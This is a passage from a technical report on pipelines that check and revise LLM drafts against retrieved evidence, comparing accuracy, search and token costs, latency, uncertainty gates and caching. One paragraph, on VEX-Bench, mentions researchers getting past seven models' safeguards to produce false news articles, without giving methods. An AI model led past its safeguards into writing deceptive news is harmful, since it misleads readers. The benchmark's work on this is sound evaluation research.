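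Giving models the right passage helped more than giving them more search results. In a separate test with two models that could run their own searches, returning 20 results per search instead of five made the page with the answer appear 8.6 points more often, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. When Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage directly into the model's input, accuracy was 51.0 points higher than with a neutral passage for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron. Those last two figures come from only about 25 questions per model, all chosen because the model had got them wrong, so they don't show how often good evidence would make a model change a right answer.

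### Drafts with few errors

Any method that rewrites text risks damaging true claims. Suppose a method fixes half of the false claims in a draft and spoils 5% of the true ones. In a draft with 12 true claims and 8 false ones, it fixes 4 and spoils 0.6 on average. In a draft with 18 true claims and 2 false ones, it fixes 1 and spoils 0.9, so it is barely worth using.

The history answers in the FactCorrector experiment, written by Llama 3.3 70B, were in this position. Two of the four judging models scored them at 0.89 before any revision. FactCorrector raised average precision by about 0.01 and RAC raised it by about 0.02, while question search and self-revision lowered it. The worst result again came from self-revision by gpt-oss-120b, which expanded the answers from 18 claims to 42 and cut precision from 0.69 to 0.42. When the other three models revised from memory, precision fell by about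 0.02 on average.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also measured directly how often each method preserves the meaning of a true claim. They took 100 true claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave the retrieval methods one passage that supported each claim and one that contradicted it. The right response was to leave the claim alone, so a judging model checked whether the revised claim still meant the same thing. Averaged over five models, RAC preserved the meaning of 82% of the claims, FactCorrector 78%, self-revision 28% and the question-search method 15%.

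The low scores exaggerate the problem because the instructions practically required the failure. The self-revision prompt asked for a corrected answer that didn't copy the original, which is a poor instruction when the original is right. The question-search prompt had the same rule and also called for the answer to reflect any contradictions among the sources. Its worked example changes "George has three siblings" to a statement that he has either three or four. The results for RAC and FactCorrector are more informative. Both changed about a fifth of the true claims when given one misleading passage and one sound one, though real searches will often return no misleading passage.

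### Stronger models and harder questions

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and stronger models make fewer errors on familiar topics. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 family models, without searching the web, got only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, which tests long answers on well-documented subjects. No correction method could improve that result much.

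Fan and colleagues built a harder test with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research papers and programming, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. The model searched while writing, so the test did not measure revision of a finished draft. But it shows that outside evidence can substantially reduce a strong model's hallucinations on questions that need specialised facts.

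The drop from 60% to 30% probably overstates the improvement in factuality. Outside the programming questions, models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counted as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. A model without search has to cite from memory, so it can state a true fact and still fail because it gets the reference wrong. In many of the remaining failures with search, the model cited a real source that did not support its claim. For example, one model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the set as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers to the questions should not change over time.

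A model can't tell by thinking whether a cited web page exists, but checking from outside works very well. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and, if it doesn't, looks for an archived copy of the page. The models answered 435 expert questions and could replace any links that failed.

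| Model | Broken links before | Broken links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These figures leave out the roughly 10% to 20% of links that the program could not classify, often because a site blocked it or required payment. Most of those that the researchers checked in a real browser worked. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Rao and colleagues did not ask the models to review their links without the program, so the experiment doesn't directly compare the program with self-checking.

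The smaller GPT-5-nano had the same program but still left 7.5% of its links broken in an early trial. It ran the checks but often didn't use the results, and it kept repeating links that had already failed, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

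## What infrastructure does the pipeline need, and what does one answer cost?

At late-2026 prices, checking and revising a 500-token draft (a few hundred words) with ten web searches costs about $0.10 to $0.40. The searches cost $0.10 whichever model is used, which is nearly the whole bill with a cheap model and about a quarter of it with one of the strongest. An organisation can rent every part of the pipeline, but it may need its own model and search index if its drafts are confidential.

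### The parts of the pipeline

Apart from the log, the parts in this table follow RARR's design.

| Part | Work for one draft | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Query generator | Three model calls | A language model |
| Search | One search per query | A search API or an index |
| Page fetcher and parser | Up to five pages per query | Web access, a size limit, and a parser that keeps headings |
| Ranker | A score for every four-sentence window | A small model, which can run locally |
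| Verifier | One model call per snippet | A language model |
| Editor | One model call per disagreement | A strong language model |
| Log | A record of each step | Storage, and the right to keep search results |

One language model can write the queries, check the snippets and edit the text. Gao and colleagues used PaLM for all three. Its 540 billion parameters take up about 1,080 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would fill at least 14 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kim and colleagues, who built SERC, needed only one such card, an Nvidia A100. At the same precision, their 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes and their 14-billion-parameter model about 28. They paid a company, Tavily, for search, so one card and a search account were enough to run SERC, RARR and the other methods they compared.

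The ranker is a small part of the system, but it saves a lot of money. With ten queries, RARR fetches up to fifty pages. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so fifty pages come to 125,000. At $8 per million input tokens, processing them all once would cost $1.00. The ranker picks out ten four-sentence snippets, perhaps 1,000 tokens in total, which would cost under a cent. The pipeline also needs a size limit for long documents, because a single research paper in PDF form can come to 125,000 tokens by Anthropic's figures, as much as all fifty web pages.

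A rented verifier can change without notice. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models detect made-up academic references. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the real references and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7%. A repeat of the test in September, under the same model names, gave 15.4% and 16.1%. The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect, with four versions moving a single model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Anyone running a pipeline therefore needs to rerun a fixed set of test drafts from time to time, even if they have changed nothing themselves.

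To trace a bad edit, a developer needs the draft, the query, the snippet with its address and date, the verdict, the text before and after the edit, and the model's name. The snippet is the hardest to keep because search companies restrict storage. According to the listing for Brave's search service on Amazon Web Services, customers may store results only on a plan that explicitly allows it, and standard plans don't. A developer can still log the addresses without the snippets, but the pages may change or disappear.

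### Renting search or running an index

Brave's *Getting started* page lists web search at $5 per 1,000 requests. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists it at $10. Anthropic charges the same, and both companies also charge for the tokens in the results. Google gives users of its Gemini 3 models 5,000 free searches a month, enough for 500 drafts with ten searches each, and then charges $14 per 1,000. Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing* also costs $14 per 1,000.

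These services provide different things. Brave returns addresses and text snippets, which a pipeline can pass to its own ranker. Microsoft sells its service as an add-on to its AI products, and customers can't access the output directly from other programs. RARR needs the pages themselves because it cuts them into windows and scores each one. A service that returns only a finished summary would replace several parts of the pipeline with steps the developer can't inspect.

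Renting also leaves the pipeline dependent on the supplier. RARR's public code searches through Bing, but Microsoft scheduled the Bing Search APIs for retirement on 11 August 2025 and told customers to move to Grounding with Bing. The trade news site PPC Land reported at the time that the replacement cost $35 per 1,000 searches. The price has since fallen by 60%. It's sensible to keep the search step separate from the rest of the program so that a developer can change supplier without rewriting the prompts. Switching need not hurt quality, since RARR did about as well with Bing as with Google.

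Few organisations could build a replacement for web search. According to Sacra's *Brave's privacy-driven search flywheel*, Brave's index holds 40 billion pages and takes in more than 100 million page updates a day. At Anthropic's figure of 10 kilobytes for an average page, the text alone would take up 400 terabytes. Storing that much with OpenAI's file search, at $0.10 per gigabyte per day, would cost about $37,000 a day. The index is also hard to keep fresh, because visiting every page once would take 400 days at 100 million updates a day. A search company therefore has to revisit news sites often and most other pages rarely.

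Searching an index of an organisation's own documents costs much less per search than searching the web. With OpenAI's file search, a 10-gigabyte index costs $0.90 a day, because the first gigabyte is free, and searches cost $2.50 per 1,000. Ten searches then cost $0.025 instead of $0.10. If the documents cover the same claims as the web would, the savings cover the storage cost at 120 searches a day, or twelve drafts. The index may take up more space than the original files, which would raise this break-even number somewhat. Gao and colleagues designed RARR so that users can restrict its search to a collection they trust, and a small, well-kept collection also avoids many of the unreliable pages that a web search returns.

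A private index covers less than the web, though, and is only as current as its last update. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that even the large academic databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv routinely lack papers that one of the others has, and that databases lag on recent work. If a search of a limited index finds nothing, that is little evidence against the claim. A pipeline that deletes unsupported claims, as SERC does, will therefore delete more true statements with a narrow index than with web search.

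Privacy is the strongest reason for an organisation to run its own search index. If it uses a hosted model and a commercial search service, the model company receives the whole draft and the search company receives questions about it. Running an open model on its own machines keeps the draft in-house, but the search queries can still reveal the draft's subject. To keep the queries in-house too, the organisation also needs its own index.

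Contracts can reduce the risk by limiting where the text is processed and how long a company keeps it, but the text still leaves the organisation. Brave's enterprise plan includes zero data retention, according to CostBench's *All Brave Search API Plans & Pricing*. For recent models, OpenAI charges 10% more to process text in a chosen region, and Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States.

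### The cost formula

The cost of checking and revising one draft is

cost = *N* × *s* + Σ over all model calls of [ input tokens × *i* + output tokens × *o* ]

where *N* is the number of searches, *s* is the price of one search, and *i* and *o* are the prices of an input token and an output token. The model calls are those that write queries, check snippets and make edits. Text that the model reads, including the evidence, counts as input, and text that it writes counts as output. The formula leaves out the draft itself, which the user pays for anyway, and the cost of running a local ranker.

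Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, counted tokens and searches in the same way for a system that verifies its answers by searching. They used GPT-5-mini, an older cheap model, at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, and paid $10 per 1,000 searches. Suppose RARR makes ten searches for a draft and uses 30,000 tokens, close to what Kim and colleagues measured, and that 28,000 of them are input. At those prices,

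searches: 10 × $0.01 = $0.100

input: 28,000 × $0.25 / 1,000,000 = $0.007

output: 2,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.004

The total is $0.111, and searches make up 90% of it. A self-checking method might instead sample ten more answers of 500 tokens each, which costs 5,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.01, about a tenth as much.

The next table repeats the calculation with official prices from late 2026. The cheap models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the mid-priced ones are GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the expensive ones are GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The two companies charge the same at each level.

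| Models | Input / output price per million tokens | Ten searches | Tokens | Retrieve and revise, total | Ten new samples | Samples plus comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (older) | $0.25 / $2 | $0.100 | $0.011 | $0.111 | $0.010 | $0.038 |
| Cheap | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.100 | $0.004 | $0.104 | $0.003 | $0.014 |
| Mid-priced | $2 / $10 | $0.100 | $0.076 | $0.176 | $0.050 | $0.270 |
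| Expensive | $8 / $40 | $0.100 | $0.304 | $0.404 | $0.200 | $1.080 |

With a cheap model, retrieval costs about 40 times as much as sampling, and nearly all of the difference is the search fee. For 100,000 drafts a month, retrieval costs about $10,400 and sampling about $250. With an expensive model, retrieval costs only about twice as much as sampling, because tokens cost 80 times as much as with the cheap model while the search fee is the same.

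The last column shows why sampling is not always the cheaper option. The new answers must be compared with the draft, and SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence against every sample. For a draft of 20 sentences and ten samples, it would make 200 comparisons. If each comparison has about 550 tokens of input, that adds 110,000 tokens. With an expensive model, the full self-check then costs $1.08, more than twice as much as retrieving and revising. Using a cheap model for the comparisons brings the total down to about $0.21. Voting on short answers does not require these comparisons.

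If the pipeline looked up each claim separately, a biography with 24 claims would need 24 searches, which would cost $0.24 at $10 per 1,000. SERC needs fewer searches because it writes one query per sentence. Some systems reduce the number further by searching only for doubtful claims.

Reasoning models can cost much more than these estimates, because companies such as Google charge for thinking tokens as output. In this example, RARR makes three calls for queries, ten for checks and perhaps three for edits. If the model uses 500 thinking tokens in each of the 16 calls, it adds 8,000 output tokens. These cost less than half a cent with a cheap model but $0.32 with an expensive one, where they double the token cost.

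Prompt caching lowers the cost. RARR puts the same worked examples at the start of every request of a given type, so the model provider can reuse its earlier processing of them. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra instead of $8, and Anthropic charges $0.20 for Claude Fable 5.2. If 16,000 of the 28,000 input tokens are repeated examples, caching cuts Astra's token cost from $0.30 to about $0.18 and the total from $0.40 to $0.28. The first request costs somewhat more because it fills the cache, but a busy service can spread that extra cost over many drafts.

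Developers can also reserve the expensive model for the edits, since RARR performed almost as well with a smaller model writing the queries, except on chains of reasoning. Suppose the edits use 7,000 of the input tokens and 1,000 of the output tokens. If GPT-6.2 Astra does only the edits and GPT-6 Luna does everything else, the tokens cost about $0.10 and the whole revision costs about $0.20, half as much as with Astra throughout. Some developers go further and train a small model to make the edits.

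Using a cheap model as the verifier is riskier than using one to write queries. In HALLMARK, the smaller open models that Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested flagged more than 95% of all references as made up, whether or not they were real. Those models judged from memory, and a verifier with a relevant snippet has an easier task. But if a cheap verifier wrongly reports conflicts, the pipeline runs the expensive editor to make changes that it shouldn't make.

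### Measured costs

Kim and colleagues measured the average number of tokens that each method used per biography, with the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Tokens per biography | Cost at $0.25 per million | Cost at $8 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe with search | 21,994 | $0.005 | $0.18 |
| Re-Ex | 27,352 | $0.007 | $0.22 |
| RARR | 29,658 | $0.007 | $0.24 |
| SERC | 39,492 | $0.010 | $0.32 |
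| SERC with one query per claim | 72,634 | $0.018 | $0.58 |

The published totals combine input and output, so the two cost columns use the input price for everything, which makes them somewhat too low. They also leave out search fees.

The researchers capped each piece of generated text at 512 tokens, so RARR used at least 58 times as many tokens as the longest biography it could have received. Most of RARR's tokens were probably evidence. SERC takes up to eight results per search and cuts them off at 20,000 characters, or about 5,000 tokens, so eight full searches would add about 40,000 tokens.

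SERC uses 33% more tokens than RARR. The 45.6% saving that Kim and colleagues emphasise is relative to their own version of SERC that writes a query for every claim. The extra 9,800 tokens over RARR cost a quarter of a cent at the low price and about 8 cents at the high one. SERC's precision on these biographies was almost six points higher than RARR's, which is well worth the extra cost with a cheap model. With an expensive model, the extra cost matters more, and the gain could be smaller because a stronger model makes fewer errors to begin with.

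In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used several methods to get past seven models' safeguards and have them write false or misleading news articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the articles with web search. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. For articles by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 13.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking, total | Checking: search | Checking: tokens | Ratio |
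|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34¢ | 15.48¢ | 9.44¢ | 6.03¢ | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38¢ | 17.89¢ | 11.50¢ | 6.39¢ | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24¢ | 16.87¢ | 10.51¢ | 6.35¢ | 13.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13¢ | 21.60¢ | 14.36¢ | 7.24¢ | 169.0 |
| Average of all seven | 1.45¢ | 17.86¢ | 11.46¢ | 6.40¢ | 12.4 |

The ratio varies so widely because the writing models differ in price. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article, while the most expensive writing model cost more than 30 times as much as the cheapest. A ratio of 169 therefore reflects Grok 4.1 Fast's low price, and the cost in cents is more useful to a company planning a pipeline.

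Search made up almost two-thirds of the checking cost on average, but that share depends on the price Huang, Wu and colleagues assumed. They used the search service SerpAPI's rate of 2.5 cents per search, so the average search cost of 11.5 cents per article implies between four and five searches. At $10 per 1,000 searches, or 1 cent each, the same searches would cost 4.6 cents. Checking would then cost about 11 cents, or 7.6 times as much as writing, and search would make up 42% of it.

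The researchers estimated these token costs from the number of characters in the checking model's transcripts, so the figures may be too low if the model reread earlier text at each step. They also leave out editing, which would add to the cost. However, the articles were designed to mislead, and some contained claims that nobody could check from public sources, so an ordinary answer may need less checking.

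Search took an even larger share of the cost in *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which tested four services that find people by job, skills or location. People from Lessie, one of those services, helped write the study, but its cost figures are still useful. A cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, looked up every person the services returned and checked each one against the user's criteria. Checking all four services' results cost $0.86 per request, of which $0.75 (87%) was for search and $0.11 was for the model. As the formula predicts, search's share was higher than the 64% in *VEX-Bench*, where the checking model was more expensive.

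API bills leave out the time people spend checking the results, which can cost far more. HALLMARK gives an example from academic references, comparing a single model call with a version that allows up to five lookups per reference. With lookups, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the made-up references, up from 83.7%, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the real ones, up from 41.1%. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider it realistic that about 2% of the references submitted to a conference are made up. For 1,000 references, these rates give the following results:

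| GPT-5.1 | Made-up references caught (of 20) | Real references flagged (of 980) | Time to review all flags at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no lookups | 17 | 403 | 14 hours |
| Up to five lookups | 19 | 468 | 16 hours |

Up to 5,000 lookups would find two or three more made-up references and create over two hours of extra work. The model raised more false alarms because it flagged a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although another might have had the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was affected more, with its false-alarm rate rising from about 13% to 43% when it could call a reference-checking program.

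When the researchers ran their reference-checking program first and sent only the uncertain cases to Sonnet 4.6, the combination caught 99% of made-up references and wrongly flagged only 3.7% of real ones, so the lookups themselves were not the problem. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit on performance because they developed the program alongside the test. A false alarm takes a human reviewer two minutes to check, but a retrieve-and-revise pipeline usually has no human reviewer, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary edit or deletion.

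### Waiting for the answer

A pipeline can't start until the draft is complete, so all of its running time adds to the time the model takes to write the answer. RARR can write its three sets of queries in parallel, and can do the same with the searches and page fetches. The checking and editing that follow are slow because each check uses the text left by the previous edit, so RARR has to handle the snippets one after another.

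In HALLMARK, most models typically took between 1 and 10 seconds for a single call, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, took about 19. Suppose that each call takes 3 seconds and that searching, fetching and ranking take 5 seconds together. With ten snippets and three edits, RARR takes

3 (queries) + 5 (evidence) + 10 × 3 (checks) + 3 × 3 (edits) = 47 seconds

At 19 seconds per call, the same draft would take over four and a half minutes.

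Much of this waiting is avoidable, because the text only changes when RARR accepts an edit. A developer could run all ten checks at once, make the first edit needed, and then repeat the checks only for later snippets. If the edits come at the third, sixth and ninth snippets, this takes four rounds of checks and three edits, and the total falls to 29 seconds. The order of edits stays the same, but the pipeline makes 22 checks instead of ten. Giving the editor all the conflicting snippets in one call would cut the time to about 14 seconds, but it would replace several small edits with one large one, so RARR's limit on edit size would need to change.

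Kim and colleagues consider SERC better suited to offline work than to live answers. They suggest checking sentences in parallel as a future improvement, but SERC would still have to rewrite them in order, because it uses the previous sentences as context for each new one. They also chose to pass corrections through the text only once, since repeating the step until nothing changed would take too long.

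Parallel work helps most when there are many drafts to check. The full *PeopleSearchBench* evaluation took 4.9 hours with one task at a time and about 1.2 hours with eight. Search companies limit this speedup by capping requests. If each draft needs ten searches, Brave's limit of 50 requests per second is enough to start five drafts per second. Microsoft allows 150 requests per second but only a million a day, enough to check at most 100,000 drafts a day.

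Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, which would raise the token cost in the earlier example from $0.30 to $0.61. Because it speeds up only the output, it helps more with edits, where the model writes out the whole text again, than with short verdicts.

Checking a draft costs less if the results can wait. Anthropic halves its token prices for work submitted in batches, and OpenAI takes 30% off some requests if it can take up to two hours to complete them. But RARR can't submit a whole revision as one request. A revision with ten snippets and three edits needs 14 rounds of requests (one for the queries, ten for the checks and three for the edits), and each round has to wait for the previous one. At up to two hours per round, the revision could take up to 28 hours, and OpenAI's discount would save about 9 cents with GPT-6.2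 Astra.

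## Can retrieval be kept for the claims that need it?

A pipeline can make far fewer searches than one per claim and still fix most of the errors that searching for every claim would have found. If several claims share one search, the pipeline can still check each of them against some evidence, but skipping the search wherever the model seems sure leaves its confident errors in the answer.

### One search per answer

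Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*, describe a pipeline that searches once for the whole answer. For a biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan, it takes four steps:

1. Search on the user's request. For biographies, the query is the person's name plus "Wikipedia", and the pipeline keeps the first Wikipedia page that mentions the name.
2. Split the draft into claims, one of which gives his birth date as 12 March 1976.
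3. Give a model each claim together with the page, and ask it to correct the claim or repeat it unchanged. Here the birth date becomes 20 March 1977, and the year of his acting debut changes from 2003 to 2002.
4. Rewrite the draft using the corrected claims.

If the model wrote the draft from retrieved documents, RAC adds a check before the third step and corrects only the claims that the documents contradict.

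Li and Flanigan compared RAC with RARR and two other pipelines, CRITIC and EVER. CRITIC revises the answer in three rounds with one search in each, and EVER makes three searches for every sentence. The table gives the number of searches for a ten-sentence draft, assuming RARR generates two questions per sentence. It shows time and tokens as multiples of what a model needs to write a biography from retrieved documents without correcting it.

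| Method | Searches | For ten sentences | Time | Tokens | FActScore, GPT-3.5 | FActScore, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | none | 0 | – | – | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| RAC | one | 1 | 3.9× | 3× | 88.2 | 94.7 |
| CRITIC | three | 3 | 10× | 21× | 85.2 | 90.6 |
| RARR | one per question | 20 | 70× | 21× | 79.6 | 91.1 |
| EVER | three per sentence | 30 | 150× | 13× | 93.3 | 94.7 |

RAC took about one-eighteenth as long as RARR. EVER was five points more accurate than RAC on GPT-3.5's drafts but no more accurate on GPT-4o's, and it took 38 times as long as RAC.

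For the accuracy scores, though, Li and Flanigan gave the other pipelines the documents that RAC had found, so the scores don't compare one search with many, and RARR's small gains reflect its editing. Even with RAC's documents supplied, CRITIC took 8.1 times as long as plain writing and a version of EVER took 98 times as long, so searches don't explain most of the difference in speed. Most of the delay in those runs comes from model calls that have to run one after another.

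The biography test also suits a single search unusually well, because one Wikipedia page covers most of the claims and the scoring uses Wikipedia too. When Li and Flanigan supplied the exact reference articles instead of search results, RAC's score on GPT-3.5's drafts rose only from 88.2 to 88.4. On 100 broader questions from LongFact, RAC raised GPT-4o's score from 71.9 to 73.6, with a margin of error of 11 points, so that test gives no real evidence of a gain. (The version of RAC that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran against FactCorrector searched for each claim, so its scores there don't test the single search either.)

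Correcting every claim can also produce odd text. RAC's biography of the actress Sara Paxton says that she "did not release a debut album" under a title the draft had invented, and that the passage doesn't mention her work for animal welfare. A reader who never saw the draft wouldn't know why these sentences are there.

RAC's optional check shows that filtering claims before correcting them can remove nearly all of the gain. Llama 2 7B's own drafts scored 48.7, and they scored 79.8 after the same model corrected every claim. When it first labelled the claims and corrected only those it had marked false, they scored 50.4, even though the model had the right page while labelling. With GPT-3.5 the check made almost no difference (88.0 against 88.2). A filter that decides which claims need retrieval has a harder task, because it has to judge them without any evidence.

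### Searching only when the checker is unsure

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, built a fact-checker that works this way. It labels one claim at a time as true or false, but doesn't rewrite anything. In each round the model either gives a verdict or writes a search query, depending on how confident it is. It has no evidence in the first round, so a verdict then comes purely from memory. After a fixed number of searches, it has to give a verdict.

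With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5 compared with the average of several other checkers, some of them expensive. Compared with its closest rival, SAFE, which searches several times for every claim, the factors are about 3 and 15. The costs in the table cover 559 claims from three datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates for one of those datasets, FacTool-QA.

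| Checker, with GPT-4o-mini | Model cost | Search cost | Searches per claim | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims flagged (of 177) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | $0.43 | $2.93 | about 5 | 44 | 32 |
| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | about 0.3 | 33 | 21 |
| FIRE, search off | $0.11 | none | 0 | 27 | 28 |

On one dataset, FIRE missed 23 of the 56 false claims and SAFE missed 12. Xie and colleagues describe the checkers' accuracy as similar, which is fair if a missed error and a false alarm count the same. On the other two datasets, the checkers caught nearly equal shares of the false claims, probably because those claims draw more on common knowledge. FIRE therefore misses more errors about rarer facts, where retrieval should help most.

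GPT-4o did better on FacTool-QA, catching about 40 false claims with FIRE and 43 with SAFE. It also searched three times as often as GPT-4o-mini, so the weaker model relied on its memory more often. GPT-4o-mini's confidence depended heavily on the prompt. It judged most claims in one dataset without searching when it could write out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most claims when the prompt forbade written reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that the model searches when it lacks a fact, because the prompt didn't change which facts it had learned.

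The obvious fix is to force at least one search per claim. Xie and colleagues tried this on a development set and concluded that it nearly doubled the search cost without improving performance. By their figures, the forced search raised the share of false claims caught from 74% to 78% and lowered the share of true claims accepted from 84% to 81%. That is about six more errors caught among 159 false claims, and about 14 more false alarms. Someone paying for retrieval to find errors might well accept that trade.

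More recent work makes the decision for groups of claims. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to group the claims in an answer by subject and rate its confidence in each. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. If its confidence is low for even one, it searches for evidence on the whole group and keeps a short summary to use for all the claims. A false claim rated with high confidence can therefore still be checked against evidence if it shares a group with a low-confidence claim. SERC's single query per sentence has a similar effect.

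EAVer averaged 3.1 searches per answer, while FIRE averaged 38 and SAFE 107. The older systems check claim by claim, and between 24% and 67% of the links such checkers found for an answer were repeats. Time is another reason to process claims together. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking them separately can take over 100 seconds per answer.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often a checker accepts an unsupported claim, the error that matters most for a gate. On a test with human labels, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, accepted 61% and 42% of the unsupported claims. EAVer accepted 36%, about the same as VeriFastScore, which made five times as many searches. On a second test, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69%. An unsupported claim can still be true, so not every acceptance is a mistake, but these rates suggest that even a strong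 2026 model working from memory is poor at identifying which claims can skip retrieval.

### Measuring uncertainty instead of asking

FIRE and EAVer rely on the model's own report of its confidence. A system can instead compute a score from the way the model answers. One of the simplest scores is mean entropy, which applies the formula used in semantic entropy to the model's probabilities for each next token and averages the results over the answer. It needs only one answer instead of several samples, but the developer must be able to see the probabilities.

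In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 27 uncertainty scores against eight purpose-built systems, using Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. With the scores, the model first answers from memory. If the score shows too much uncertainty, the system searches once and the model answers again. Lexical similarity, one of the best scores, measures how much the wording of several sampled answers overlaps. Among the purpose-built systems, DRAGIN searches whenever an important word looks uncertain during writing, and Rowen compares answers across two languages and across models.

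| Method | Natural Questions: correct | Model calls | Searches | HotpotQA: correct | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 28.6% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search | 49.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 41.0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Lexical similarity | 51.2% | 1.6 | 0.58 | 41.0% | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 4.5 | 2.24 | 43.0% | 5.1 | 2.56 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 49.4% | 55.0 | 7.27 | 35.4% | 59.8 | 7.63 |
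| Perfect gate | 60.8% | 1.6 | 0.55 | 46.0% | 1.7 | 0.71 |

Deciding when to search can take many model calls. Rowen made 55 calls per question to decide, and was no more accurate on Natural Questions than a system that always searched. At late-2026 prices, those calls could easily cost more than the searches they were meant to avoid. The call count for lexical similarity is somewhat understated, because it is always about one plus the number of searches and so seems to treat a batch of samples as one call.

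Simple scores saved searches only on easier questions. On TriviaQA, searching every time lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%, while a gate based on lexical similarity searched for 22% of the questions and reached 64.6%. Differences of about two points could be chance. On the harder HotpotQA questions, the gate searched 95% of the time, so it added a model call and saved almost no searches. The perfect gate, which searches only when the model's own answer is wrong, beats both never and always searching because retrieval sometimes replaces a correct answer from memory with a wrong one.

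The most practical test used 1,659 real questions from users of a commercial system, with answers rated 0, 0.5 or 1 for usefulness.

| Method | Share of questions searched | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.442 |
| Lexical similarity | 1% | 0.443 |
| Mean entropy | 42% | 0.601 |
| SAR (weighted entropy) | 91% | 0.728 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.736 |
| Perfect gate | 48% | 0.743 |

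Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can reduce searches without a substantial loss of quality. Their results support this only for the scores that triggered a search more than 90% of the time. Lexical similarity, which had done well on Natural Questions, triggered almost no searches and gained nothing. Mean entropy triggered a search for 42% of the questions and lost almost half of the benefit of searching. Searching for a random 42% would have scored about 0.57, so choosing by entropy added only about 0.04. A perfect gate could have halved the searches without lowering quality, but none of the scores came close to identifying which questions needed one.

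The gates also needed a threshold fitted to training questions. When the researchers moved a gate to a new dataset, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the gate became worse at identifying questions the model could answer without retrieval and tended to trigger more searches. It makes sense to set the threshold using the traffic the gate will handle.

### Reusing earlier searches

A cache can reduce the number of searches without any test of whether the model already knows the answer. *Cortex* (Ruan, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cache for programs that search the web. When a new query arrives, Cortex compares numerical representations of the text to find stored queries with a similar meaning. A small language model then checks whether the stored result answers the new query. If it does, Cortex returns that result. Otherwise, it runs the search and saves what it finds.

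Without the judging step, accuracy on one set of questions was 0.69 instead of 0.79. Fact-checking queries are especially prone to errors here because nearly identical questions can have different answers. For example, "When did the 6th Central Pay Commission report?" has a different answer from the same question about the 7th.

Stored results also go out of date. Cortex scores each one from 1 to 10 for how long it should stay valid, and uses the score to set an expiry time. The painter of the *Mona Lisa* gets 10, the current US president gets 5 and today's weather in Paris gets 1. A cached page about a president can still be wrong the day after an election.

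In one test, Cortex cut search calls from about 1,300 to 103 and search fees from $6.50 to $0.64. The total bill fell only from $82.50 to $76.64, because renting the graphics card cost $76 either way. A pipeline that uses a cheap hosted model would save a much larger share, since nearly all of its bill is search fees. At the 85% hit rate that Ruan and colleagues report, ten searches at a cent each would cost 1.5 cents instead of 10.

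That hit rate is optimistic for most pipelines. The researchers built the workload from about 1,000 questions and made a few of them very popular, to imitate public search trends. On programming tasks, the hit rate was about 45%. A news service whose users all ask about the same election might match the test's hit rate, but a company checking biographies of minor scientists would rarely see the same claim twice. Some search contracts also forbid storing results.

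### What a gate lets through

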